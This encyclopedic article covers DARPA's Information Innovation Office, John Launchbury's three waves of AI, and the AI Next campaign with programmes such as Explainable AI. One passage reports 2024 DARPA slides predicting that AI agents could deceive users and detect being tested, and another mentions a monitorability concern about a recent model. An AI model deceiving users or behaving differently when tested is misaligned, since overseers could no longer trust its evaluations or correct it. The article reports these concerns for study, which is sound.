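# DARPA's AI Next campaign and Assured Autonomy programme: who led them and what they set out to do

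## The DARPA office behind the work and the people who led it

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the arm of the US Defense Department that pays outside teams to do high-risk research. The department created it in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. In 2017 the agency started Assured Autonomy, a programme under Sandeep Neema to assure the safety of vehicles and other physical systems that contain machine learning. In 2018 it gathered its work on artificial intelligence into AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion. The case for the campaign rested on three waves of AI defined by John Launchbury, a former director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office (I2O). According to The Cipher Brief's *DARPA's Focus on 'Manipulated Media' Lays Out Technology for Combatting Disinformation*, I2O oversees most of the agency's AI-related computer science.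 The office has had five directors since September 2015 and has been called the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) since May 2026.

### How a programme starts and ends

DARPA runs no laboratories of its own. Its roughly 100 programme managers spend its budget mainly through contracts with companies, universities, nonprofit organisations and federal laboratories, which it calls performers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) counted more than 200 government employees and a budget of roughly $3 billion a year. By November 2024 the budget had reached $4.1 billion, according to DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024) slides.

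DARPA's director reports through a deputy under secretary to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The director oversees six technical offices, each with its own director and deputy, who oversee the programme managers.

A programme starts with a manager's idea, which the manager often has before being hired. In a question-and-answer session published by DARPA (2024), the head of I2O explained how the office hires. A candidate writes one or two short paragraphs answering three questions: what are you trying to do, how do people do it today, and what is new in your approach that might make it succeed? These are the first questions in the Heilmeier Catechism, the checklist DARPA uses to decide which risks are worth taking. The third question is the most selective. For example, anyone can answer the first two about the transporter in Star Trek, but nobody has grounds for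 thinking it might be possible. Candidates who get through several rounds of revision meet the office's managers and leaders, and finally the agency's director.

To start a programme, a manager needs the support of the technical office's director and the agency's director, and funding approval from a body called the Tech Council. DARPA then publishes a broad agency announcement, an open call for proposals. Each office also issues an office-wide announcement, which sets out its current interests and how to approach it.

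Managers have the most power at the next step, choosing the performers. They may ask outside experts to review a proposal but don't have to, whereas managers at the National Science Foundation must use review panels and choose mainly by the panels' rankings. DARPA managers also steer the technical work once it is under way. Outside full programmes, DARPA offers prizes of up to $10 million and funds small "seedling" projects, meant to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

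Managers also decide, in effect, when to stop, though again the two directors must agree. Agency directors have sometimes stopped projects before the managers did. During the Vietnam War the agency backed a "mechanical elephant" for jungle transport. Rechtin, a director of the agency, called it a "damn fool" project and cancelled it before Congress could look into it. Congress can also limit projects through the budget. In 2003 it restricted spending on Total Information Awareness, a DARPA plan to search a very large database for signs of terrorism, after critics attacked it as an invasion of Americans' privacy. For programmes that have shown their technical ideas work, a newer Transition Council can approve extra money to bring the results into use.

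Programme managers generally serve three to five years, everyone with decision authority has an expiry date on their badge, and roughly a quarter of I2O turns over each year. DARPA defends this turnover by saying that people come to get something done, not to build a career. The Congressional Research Service records the objections that an agency with so little institutional memory may pay for the same work twice, and that managers who find their own successors may keep drawing on the same network of researchers.

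### The directors of I2O

Launchbury, an expert on functional programming languages who had founded Galois in 1999, joined as a programme manager in July 2014, and DARPA made him director of I2O in September 2015. Galois' *John Launchbury to Join DARPA as Program Manager* noted that he began by taking over existing programmes, including High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which aimed to build vehicle software that hackers could not subvert. His priority for AI was the third wave, by which he meant systems that would build explanatory models of the world and adapt to context. According to Galois' *John Launchbury*, he returned to the company in 2017 as chief scientist, with the stated plan of making critical systems provably safe and secure. He later founded Tangram Flex, which helps developers build systems from components with open architectures, and became its chief technology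 officer.

His successor was Brian Pierce, a chemist by training who had spent much of his career in the aerospace industry. Pierce had been I2O's deputy director from June 2014 to June 2015 and then its acting director, apparently until Launchbury's appointment. The month he became permanent director is unclear, but *DARPA and Data* (Regli and Pierce, 2017) gives his title as director that autumn, and ARLIS, the University of Maryland laboratory he joined afterwards, dates his time in I2O's leadership to 2014–2019. AI Next therefore began under Pierce, after Launchbury had left. Pierce's own priority was "human-machine symbiosis", which sparks & honey's profile of him, *Strategic & Futuristic Technologies, Innovation, Patents*, describes as machines working as people's partners and not merely as their tools.

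William Scherlis, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a former DARPA manager, ran the office from September 2019 to May 2022. In *AI*, a slide presentation, Scherlis (2020) listed how to engineer AI into military systems safely first among his hard problems, and attributed the difficulty to machine learning's "fragility, opacity, and dynamism". He divided the office's AI work into core research, military applications, engineering systems that contain AI, and continuous evaluation. Assured Autonomy belonged to the engineering group. For military applications, he recommended starting with AI that only gives advice. He then spent a few months as special assistant to DARPA's director before returning to Carnegie Mellon.

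According to DARPA's *Kathleen Fisher*, Fisher was a programme manager in I2O from 2011 to 2014 and created HACMS, the programme Launchbury then inherited. In a 2014 test, two pilots flew a helicopter protected by HACMS software while hackers tried and failed to take control of it. Fisher returned to I2O from Tufts University as deputy director in October 2021 and became director in May 2022. Her stated priority was AI that people could trust with national security missions. In 2023 she brought about 200 people from companies, universities and government to two workshops on the subject, called AI Forward. According to ARIA, she oversaw $500 million of research, more than 50 programmes and more than 20 managers.

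Fisher next went to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's imitation of DARPA. Lewin (2025), in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*, reported her appointment as chief executive on 19 November 2025, and she started in February 2026. She has also directed a cybersecurity initiative at the think tank RAND. In an interview, ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), she singled out the agency's Safeguarded AI programme as close to her own background. The programme tries to combine AI with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves correctly.

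Patrick Lincoln has led the office since October 2025. He came from the research institute SRI, where he ran the division for information and computing sciences. He has said his priority is a return to first principles. In May 2026 he argued that rapid progress in AI makes the fundamental techniques of information processing "more critical than ever".

Several deputy directors also worked on AI. Jennifer Roberts, who had managed I2O programmes since 2015 and worked on machine learning, became deputy director in November 2019. Silicon Flatirons' *Jennifer Roberts* lists AI among her areas. Matt Turek was Fisher's deputy, was named alongside her for the office's 2024 strategy and represented its AI work in public. J.F. Mergen is deputy director under Lincoln.

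Four of these five directors came from related fields of computer science. Launchbury and Fisher worked on programming languages, Scherlis on software assurance and Lincoln on formal methods, among other things. This gives some support to the complaint about narrow networks. It may also help explain why the office kept returning to trust and proof despite so much turnover, although the harm that a faulty weapon or vehicle can do would be reason enough.

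DARPA itself changed directors more often. Arati Prabhakar left in January 2017, and her deputy, Steven Walker, was acting director until DARPA (2017) announced his appointment as director that November. DARPA (2020) dates Walker's departure to January 2019, which must be an error for 2020, because C4ISRNET (2019) reported in December 2019 that he was resigning, effective 10 January 2020. He joined Lockheed Martin days later. Peter Highnam then served as acting director until Victoria Coleman took the oath in September 2020, and again from January 2021 until Stefanie Tompkins took over in March. Stephen Winchell, who had led AI and autonomy work at the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, took the oath on 20 May 2025.

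### From "Proficient AI" to IPTO

In 2024 I2O called its AI work "Proficient AI". DARPA's *About the Information Innovation Office* listed three tasks under that heading: create state-of-the-art AI, apply it to national security, and find ways to reduce the threats that AI systems pose. The main research challenge was to define and build systems that are trustworthy, even when a skilled and well-funded adversary attacks them. According to Fisher and Turek's November 2024 slides, a trustworthy system had to operate competently, interact appropriately with people, and behave ethically and morally.

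The same slides explain why a military agency should do this work when companies were spending far more. Fisher and Turek did not believe that scaling up models would be enough, or that industry would meet every national security need by itself. Companies have enormous amounts of data and computing power, and their mistakes usually do little harm, while the military has limited data and its mistakes can be grave. I2O's mission was therefore to invent the trustworthy AI technologies "that no one else will".

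They were also worried about AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own in the digital or physical world. They predicted that such agents would be able to deceive their users and might be able to tell when someone was testing them. The "saving grace so far" was that planning is hard. The slides cited a study in which only 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, though this was reassuring only about the models of 2024. At the same meeting, the head of I2O said that the office's greatest shortage was of managers who understood AI, and that it wanted people to think about defences against artificial general intelligence (AGI). The office considered it an open question whether AGI posed an existential risk.

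DARPA (2026) announced on 20 May that it had renamed I2O, making it "once again" IPTO. The original IPTO dated from the 1960s and contributed to the origins of both AI and computer networking. J.C.R. Licklider, who directed it from 1962 to 1964, had written in 1960 of a close partnership between human brains and computers, and Fisher and Turek quoted him in 2024 when they described their vision for AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices*, officials said on a DARPA podcast that broader office titles would give programme managers more room. The change also affected performers, because DARPA put the office-wide call for proposals on hold during the transition.

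DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office*, as it stood in late 2026, lists three thrust areas:

- **SI Innovation and Execution** covers AI that uses far less energy, comes with assurance, and can work at the edge of a network, close to the soldiers who need it.
- **Inherent Security and Privacy** covers systems with protection built in from the start.
- **Resilient Megasystems** covers models of supply chains, power grids and other large interconnected systems, to find hidden risks before they cause a failure.

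"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the term as whatever US law already defines as AI, so the new name is not a technical claim.

I2O had four thrust areas in 2024. It no longer uses two of them as headings, advantage in cyber operations and confidence in the information domain, the second of which included work against disinformation. Within AI, I2O now puts energy use first. It still requires AI to be trustworthy, and now also requires that soldiers be able to understand the systems they use.

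The first thrust area also has a new aim, to "mitigate risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests". The concern had already appeared in the 2024 slides on rogue agents, but the 2024 web page mentioned only threats posed by AI systems, which could include an enemy's deepfakes. The 2026 wording refers specifically to the machine's own actions. The page covers this aim in a single sentence and names no programme under it.

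## John Launchbury's division of AI into three waves

Launchbury began talking about three waves of AI in 2015, the year he became director of I2O. He called them handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and contextual adaptation. According to Galois, he wanted to make sense of the burst of progress in machine learning and show where his office's research fitted in. DARPA posted his 16-minute talk online in early 2017, and Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* gives a written version.

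The talk was partly a reply to predictions that AI would soon overtake and perhaps displace people. VICE's *This DARPA Video Targeting AI Hype Is Necessary Viewing* recommended the talk as a rare realistic account that most non-technical people could follow. The scheme caught on, and in 2020 *AI Magazine* ran six articles exploring the three waves. *DARPA's Impact on Artificial Intelligence* (Fouse, Cross and Lapin, 2020) introduced the articles.

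### Four abilities

Launchbury rated each wave on four abilities: perceiving, learning, abstracting and reasoning. Arati Prabhakar, DARPA's director until January 2017, used the same scheme in her slides. *Powerful But Limited* treats intelligence as an ability to process information. Perceiving means taking in "rich, complex and subtle information", learning takes place within an environment, abstracting means creating new meanings, and reasoning means planning and deciding. Launchbury defined abstraction more specifically, as taking knowledge from one level or domain and applying it in another.

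| Ability | First wave | Second wave | Third wave (as Launchbury expected it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Poor | Strong | Perceives the world through its own model |
| Learning | None | Strong, given a lot of data | Learns how the model should be structured |
| Abstracting | None | Nothing new | May begin to |
| Reasoning | Strong on narrow problems | Minimal | Uses the model to reason and decide |

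Launchbury used TurboTax, the American tax software, as his example of the first wave. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to a person's wages. It can't do much else, and it doesn't learn. Launchbury didn't consider the first wave obsolete, though. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest for automated security systems, programs based on first-wave techniques analysed computer code and found vulnerabilities in it.

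These systems did much worse outdoors. In 2004 DARPA challenged teams to build cars that could drive themselves across about 150 miles of desert in California and Nevada. No car got further than eight miles. Prabhakar notes that the vehicles followed their GPS waypoints very accurately but missed obstacles or "hallucinated" them. Launchbury says they couldn't tell whether a dark shape ahead was a shadow or a rock. A year later five cars completed the course, which he attributed mainly to machine learning because it let them handle sensor data probabilistically. The races illustrate his point but don't prove it, since the teams had also had another year to improve everything else.

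By 2017 DARPA was using second-wave methods to spot cyberattacks in network traffic, share out radio frequencies, and run a ship that could spend a couple of months at sea without human direction. Launchbury stressed that such systems took a lot of work, because engineers had to build a statistical model for each problem and train it on suitable data, although people thought computers would just "learn things".

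### How a neural network separates data

Launchbury's explanation of why the second wave works starts with the manifold hypothesis. A computer can treat a photograph with a million pixels as a single point in a space with a million dimensions, each recording the brightness of one pixel. Nearly every point in that space corresponds to meaningless static. The hypothesis is that natural data falls into clumps, each forming a much smaller structure (a manifold) within the larger space. Photos of one person's face form one clump, and photos of another person's face form another.

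To recognise a face, a system has to separate the clumps. This is difficult because they wind around each other, and nobody can write down a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Launchbury reduced the problem to two dimensions, with a red curve and a blue curve coiled together like the arms of a spiral. No straight line can separate the curves as they are, but you can stretch and squash the sheet they lie on until one can.

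A neural network does this in steps. Launchbury called such networks "spreadsheets on steroids", with perhaps twenty layers of calculation, each computing new numbers from those in the layer before. A layer turns a list of numbers x into σ(Wx + b). Multiplying by the table of weights W stretches, squashes and rotates the space, adding b shifts it, and the function σ bends it. Without the bending, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single stretch and shift, which cannot uncoil a spiral.

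Engineers start with random weights, put an example through the network and get a wrong answer. They then compare it with the right answer and adjust the weights slightly to bring the two closer. Defense Media Network identifies the method as backpropagation, in which an algorithm works backward from the error through the network to change the weight of each link. Each weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L measures the error and η is a small step size. Launchbury spoke of repeating this 50,000 or 100,000 times. A network trained this way can also sort new pictures, provided they fall within the same clumps.

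### The case for a third wave

Launchbury's argument had five premises:

1. **Second-wave systems are "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".** They do well again and again, then produce something bizarre. One captioned a photograph "A young boy is holding a baseball bat", which no person looking at it would have said.
2. **People can fool them on purpose.** An engineer worked out from a vision system's own calculations how to distort a picture of a panda. The change was invisible to people, but the system became 99% certain that the animal was a gibbon.
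3. **They absorb bad data.** Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. They sent it offensive messages, it started sending offensive messages back, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours.
4. **They need too many examples.** A system may need 50,000 to 100,000 samples to become good at reading handwriting, whereas a child may need one or two.
5. **They can't explain themselves.** A system that labels a picture "cat" can report only that "cat" came out with the highest probability. Launchbury wanted it to point to the ears, paws and fur.

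Launchbury's panda example follows from his account of neural networks. If a system's answer depends on which side of a boundary a point lands, someone who knows the system's calculations can look for the smallest change that moves the point across it.

As a remedy, Launchbury proposed a system that builds an explanatory model of what it observes. His example was handwriting. The system starts with a model of how a hand moves across a page, including one description of the movements that form a four and another for a nine, instead of learning a boundary between clusters of fours and nines. Given a new character, it compares each description with the image and picks the best match. In terms of probability, it chooses the character c with the highest P(image | c).

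With a model of how the hand moves, one or two examples might be enough. Two people's handwritten fours differ mostly because their hands move differently, and the model already covers that, so an example only has to show which strokes make up a four. The system could also give the strokes it found as the reason for its answer. But somebody has to supply the model of the hand, which looks a lot like first-wave handcrafting. Launchbury hoped that systems would eventually learn how to structure such models themselves, but admitted that there was still "a whole lot of work" to do.

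In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, Gunning summed up the three waves as describe, predict and explain, and made an explanatory model central to the third. A third-wave system would build this model from information it extracted from the world, explore the model to predict and plan, and draw general principles from what it learned.

The five premises make a good case that second-wave systems had serious faults, but a weaker case that explanatory models would fix them, because Launchbury didn't consider in his talk whether much larger networks with much more data might overcome some of those faults. It's also not obvious that a third wave would have helped with Tay. A system that keeps learning from each new situation is more exposed to people who feed it bad input, unless it also has some way of judging what to believe.

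### How the claims compare with AI in 2026

Launchbury's rating of "minimal" for reasoning has aged worst. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in a simpler setting and steered the search towards another, where he thought two ideas could be combined. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's "full confidence" that it is correct. The proof is less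 clear evidence of abstraction, because Alpöge did at least some of the work of carrying ideas from one setting to another.

A test called ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to what Launchbury meant by adapting to context. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two scores for the model in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with a special setup of this kind.

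In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the near-perfect score to the test software. I think the numbers support a narrower conclusion, that Astra mostly lacked memory.

With notes alone, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored above 98% at all those settings, so extra effort made almost no difference.

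Launchbury's premise about data still holds for building a large model, which takes a vast amount of data. But these results also show that, once trained, Astra learned an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, without first being given a model of the game.

Unreliability has been harder to fix. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and solved every family at least once. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Small error rates add up, so a system that is right 97% of the time gets four independent tries in a row right only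 about 89% of the time.

The benchmark overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed. They also required each failure to look absurd to a person, which is very close to Launchbury's complaint about the baseball bat. His phrase "individually unreliable" still fits, though the best models now fail much less often.

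Launchbury rated perception as a strength of the second wave, yet visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helps much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found accuracy of only 4.6% to 27.5% on counting. Launchbury was talking about telling one face or vowel from another, which is easier than counting objects in a cluttered scene. Even so, a model can now help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still miscount everyday objects, which is roughly the reverse of what his ratings would suggest.

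Good scores on unaltered inputs are no evidence that a system can withstand an attack. The engineer who fooled the vision system started with an image of a panda that the system had recognised correctly.

Explanations are harder to judge, partly because people disagree about what a good one is. *DARPA three waves of AI* (2017), a blog post that otherwise praised the talk, objected that humans fail Launchbury's test too. Someone who recognises a cat can mention its fur and shape but can't report what their visual cortex did, so their explanation is a description after the fact. A machine's list of ears, paws and fur might likewise have little to do with how it reached the answer. Gunning proposed the more practical standard of whether an explanation helps users predict what the system will do and when it will fail. An explanation could meet that standard without describing every calculation.

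The evidence from Astra is mixed here. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand, which is more than a bare probability. But its best scores came when the software preserved a reasoning state that ARC Prize calls "opaque". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the model appears to be harder to monitor than earlier ones, though he stresses that his assessment is very tentative.

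Conscious Entities' *Third Wave AI?*, a 2018 blog post, warned that insisting on explanations people can understand might rule out useful methods slightly beyond human grasp. A good example is the Riemann proof, which Alpöge released only as code, without a paper, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Mathematicians can trust the result before they understand it because Lean checks each step, but a car deciding whether a dark shape is a rock has no such checker.

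### Has the third wave arrived?

Launchbury returned to the scheme after ChatGPT appeared. In *The Trajectory of AI*, a talk that his company, Galois, published in December 2023, he used the three waves to interpret large language models and frame choices about their use. He thought the reminder was timely because "many crazy claims are made about" these models. In *AI + formal methods*, Galois now describes AI as not reliable or trustworthy on its own, and pairs it with mathematical proof that critical outputs are correct.

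Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (July 2025) argues that the third wave is still to come. It places language models in the second wave because they learn statistical associations from ever larger datasets, and expects the third to come from combining neural networks with symbolic methods (explicit rules and logic). It treats DARPA's funding of a programme to do this as a sign that the problem remains unsolved. That is weak evidence, since DARPA exists to fund ideas that may turn out to be unnecessary. The article also predates the results of 2026.

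The opposite view is that statistical learning acquired third-wave abilities as it grew. The best evidence for this is Astra, which built a model of each new game, used it to plan, and adapted to unfamiliar situations. These abilities are close to Launchbury's description of the third wave.

Yet Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, considers the same result "extraordinarily vindicating", because the model explicitly creates and manipulates symbols. Whether he or the believers in scale deserve more credit depends on how Astra came to work this way, which he complains outsiders know little about. He also doubts how robust the ability is, and expects it to work best where answers are easy to verify. The Riemann proof is also a hybrid, since a learned model helped to find the argument and a rule-based program checked it. Launchbury had said that the first two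 waves needed to come together, so this counts somewhat in his favour. Many of the third wave's abilities seem to have arrived, but the reliability and clear explanations he wanted from it have not.

The scheme may also be too simple. Conscious Entities called the three waves "a bit of a rhetorical trick" that presents a contentious history as a simple progression and leaves out the dead ends and periods of disillusion. It argued that this makes the third wave seem inevitable, "so that we ask only when and by whom, not whether and how". Seven years later, Forecast International ended its article by saying it was merely a question of "when, and by whom".

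The categories also overlapped from the start. Prabhakar listed AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as second wave. AlphaGo learned from data, but it also searched ahead through possible moves using rules its programmers had written.

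## AI Next: the money, the programmes and the results

Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, announced AI Next on 7 September 2018, in his closing remarks at a symposium during the agency's 60th year. DARPA (2018) described the campaign as a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in "new and existing programs". Walker said the aim was to turn computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving". Existing machines couldn't reason about context, so their training had to cover every possible situation, which he called costly and ultimately impossible. He wanted machines that could recognise an unfamiliar situation and adapt to it, which is what Launchbury meant by a third wave of AI.

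### Five areas and a fast track

Walker's deputy, Peter Highnam, gave a Senate subcommittee a fuller account in March 2019. Highnam (2019), in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, divided the work into five areas:

- **New capabilities** meant applying AI to military problems, from analysing cyberattacks to controlling prosthetic limbs, and automating slow Pentagon procedures.
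- **Robust AI** meant finding out how AI systems fail, so that troops in the field could rely on them.
- **Adversarial AI** meant protecting machine learning from doctored inputs, corrupted training data and hacking.
- **High-performance AI** meant using less electricity and less labelled data. Highnam said DARPA had already run AI algorithms on analogue hardware with a thousandfold gain in both speed and power efficiency over the best digital processors.
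- **Next-generation AI** meant systems that explain their actions and reason with common sense.

Only next-generation AI depended on the idea of a third wave. The other four areas would have been worth funding even if the third wave never came. Highnam more or less acknowledged this in July 2019 when he told reporters, "We haven't completed the second wave of technologies" (DSIAC, *Algorithmic Warfare*, 2019).

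The campaign also had a fast track, AI Exploration, which DARPA had announced in July 2018. Projects were to start within three months of a call for proposals, and researchers then had 18 months to find out whether an idea was feasible. Highnam (2018) presented these projects as a way to measure risks early so that DARPA could start full programmes sooner.

### What the $2 billion meant

DARPA planned to spend the $2 billion over about five years. AFP's *US military investing $2 bn in 'next generation' artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that the agency would fund around 20 existing projects in that period and launch new ones over the following 12 months. The plan averaged about $400 million a year, close to the budgets that followed. DARPA requested $409 million for AI research and development in fiscal 2020, according to Inside Defense, and the White House put the figure for fiscal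 2021 at $459 million. The request for the whole agency in fiscal 2019 was $3.4 billion.

The two years total $868 million, or 43% of $2 billion. To reach $2 billion, DARPA needed only about $377 million in each of the other three years, which is less than either known figure. So it's believable that the agency invested more than $2 billion through AI Next, as it later stated in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. But the annual figures cover AI research across DARPA and may include work outside the campaign.

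It's harder to tell how much of the $2 billion was new money. The 2020 request included a $65 million rise for the main AI portfolio, and the 2021 budget added $50 million more. If the rest of DARPA's AI spending held steady, the agency budgeted $65 million above the 2019 level in 2020 and $115 million above it in 2021, for a total of $180 million, about a fifth of the two-year total. The real share was probably higher, because Inside Defense also mentions other increases and new projects in the 2020 request. Still, it seems DARPA would have spent much of the $2 billion on AI anyway. Highnam told the Senate that AI Next was "simply a continuing part" of the agency's historic investment.

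The programme counts are confusing too:

| Date | Programmes advancing AI | Programmes applying AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | More than 20 | More than 60 |
| March 2019 | More than 24 | More than 55 in one passage, more than 60 in another |
| After the 2023 workshops | More than 30 | About 70% of all DARPA programmes benefit from AI |

DARPA's *AI Next* page, which marks the campaign as complete, gives a single figure of "some 50 new and existing programs". This can't be the total for the two groups, which came to more than 80 in 2018. It most likely counts the programmes advancing AI over the whole campaign, about 20 that were running in 2018 and about 30 that started later. The page doesn't list the 50, so this is a guess.

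Nobody seems to have run AI Next as a whole. Walker announced it and Highnam explained it to Congress, but the DARPA page lists no one in charge, and individual programmes had their own managers. In a 2024 CSIS interview, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, Matt Turek described ideas at the agency as "very bottom-up-driven". AI Next was closer to a name for a portfolio than a programme, so it is hard to say whether the campaign succeeded, though its individual programmes are easier to judge.

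### Explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) started in May 2017, over a year before the launch of AI Next, which it became part of. David Gunning created the programme, and Turek ran it for its last couple of years. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha start from an apparent trade-off in which the methods that predict best, such as deep neural networks, are often the hardest to explain, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. They drew this as a graph but called it "notional", because it showed an assumption rather than measurements.

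Eleven teams looked for ways around the trade-off. DARPA had three strategies in mind:

1. Change a deep network so that it learns features people can recognise, or generates explanations alongside its answers.
2. Use a model whose structure people can follow, such as a model of causes and effects.
3. Treat the system as a black box, vary what goes in, watch what comes out, and infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

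Another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The developers worked on two kinds of problem. In one, an intelligence analyst decides which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and in the other, an operator decides which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

Gunning and Aha argued that measuring an explanation required testing it on people. The plan was to compare users who got full, partial or no explanations, and to add a control with a conventional system that couldn't explain itself. The teams would measure whether users liked the explanations, understood the system, did the task better and trusted the system appropriately, meaning they relied on it when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong.

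Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report that 12,700 people took part in the studies, about 10,800 of them without supervision, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. This is encouraging for the military, because an operator most needs a reason to overrule the machine when it is wrong.

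Some of the techniques also made systems more accurate. One, called Guided Zoom, checks whether the evidence behind a classification resembles the evidence the system learned from in training, and corrects the answer if necessary. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft, which cut errors by between 11% and 15%. These modest gains show that making a system explain its answers doesn't always make it less accurate.

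Rutgers University and GE Healthcare studied an algorithm that looked for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. Radiologists saw example images chosen to explain the algorithm's decisions. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This meets Gunning's standard for a useful explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanations help patients, since a doctor might correctly predict a wrong diagnosis.

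Turek also reported that people trusted self-driving cars significantly more when they could give the cars advice, such as a written rule, than when the cars only explained themselves. The advice also made the cars safer. However, the programme's stated aim was appropriate trust, which doesn't necessarily mean more trust.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives a franker account of the difficulties. The team had built a tool called CAMEL, which identifies concepts inside a trained system that users would recognise, tests the effect of adding or removing them, and uses the results to explain the system's behaviour in terms of cause and effect. In their main study, people played a small game in StarCraft II, first alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the same kind of helper after CAMEL had explained it. Players started with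 "impressively wrong mental models" of the AI, which the team had to overcome. Those with better mental models worked better with it. This supports Gunning's original idea, although players who understood the AI better may simply have been better at the game.

By 2024 Turek thought XAI had helped advance the field but that a lot of work remained. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, noted that large language models often give false explanations of their answers. User studies can miss this problem, because users may still find a false explanation satisfying.

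### Machine Common Sense

Highnam told the Senate that the real breakthrough in AI would come only when machines acquired common sense. For example, an AI adviser in a war zone has to know what each person already knows, because soldiers will soon switch off a machine that interrupts them to state the obvious. DARPA launched Machine Common Sense in October 2018 to work on this. In Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018), Gunning called the lack of common sense one of the biggest barriers between narrow AI and more general AI.

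The programme had two strategies. One was to build systems that learn from experience, as infants do, about objects, places and agents (things that act on purpose). The other was to build a store of everyday knowledge by reading the web and test it on questions from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

For the infant strategy, DARPA needed a way to test systems that might not use language. Its evaluation team drew on the work of psychologists, who have studied infants' understanding since the 1960s. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) describes one set of tests, made for the programme and consisting of 8,400 animations. A model is first shown a figure behaving in a certain way, perhaps jumping over a wall to reach an object, and then has to judge whether the figure's behaviour in another scene is surprising. For example,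 it should judge the behaviour surprising if the wall has gone and the figure jumps anyway.

The results were mixed. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), who were on the evaluation team, wrote that AI systems "do not exhibit human-like common sense". That June, DARPA (2022) reported that robots trained only in simulation had got better at grasping objects, adapting to obstacles and changing speed. These skills are useful but fall far short of knowing when to interrupt a soldier. Moore later gave a talk, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, billed as a "post-mortem evaluation" of the programme. One of its subjects was the weaknesses the programme had exposed in AI.

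Meanwhile, companies used a strategy similar to web reading on a far larger scale, training language models to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. In 2020 this looked unpromising as a route to common sense. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, listed extended conversation among the tasks that machine learning had failed to solve. They suggested that nobody had an effective way to represent what one speaker thinks another believes. By the end of 2022 ChatGPT was holding long conversations, although nobody had designed such a representation for it by hand. Machine Common Sense may turn out to have contributed more to testing machines for common sense than to building it.

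A related programme, Lifelong Learning Machines, had been working since 2017 on systems that learn while in use without losing what they have already learned. By March 2019 it had produced a neural network that could replicate itself.

### Two deadlines and some working tools

DARPA's announcement mentioned two goals that anyone could check, vetting security clearances within a week and accrediting software within a day, but said only that the campaign "may" explore them. A month later Highnam listed both as challenges to "inspire" researchers, alongside designing chips ten times faster and bridging breaks in the spinal cord. In his Senate testimony he left out clearances and said that automating accreditation "now appears possible", but gave no time limit. DARPA's page on the completed campaign lists both tasks without the time limits.

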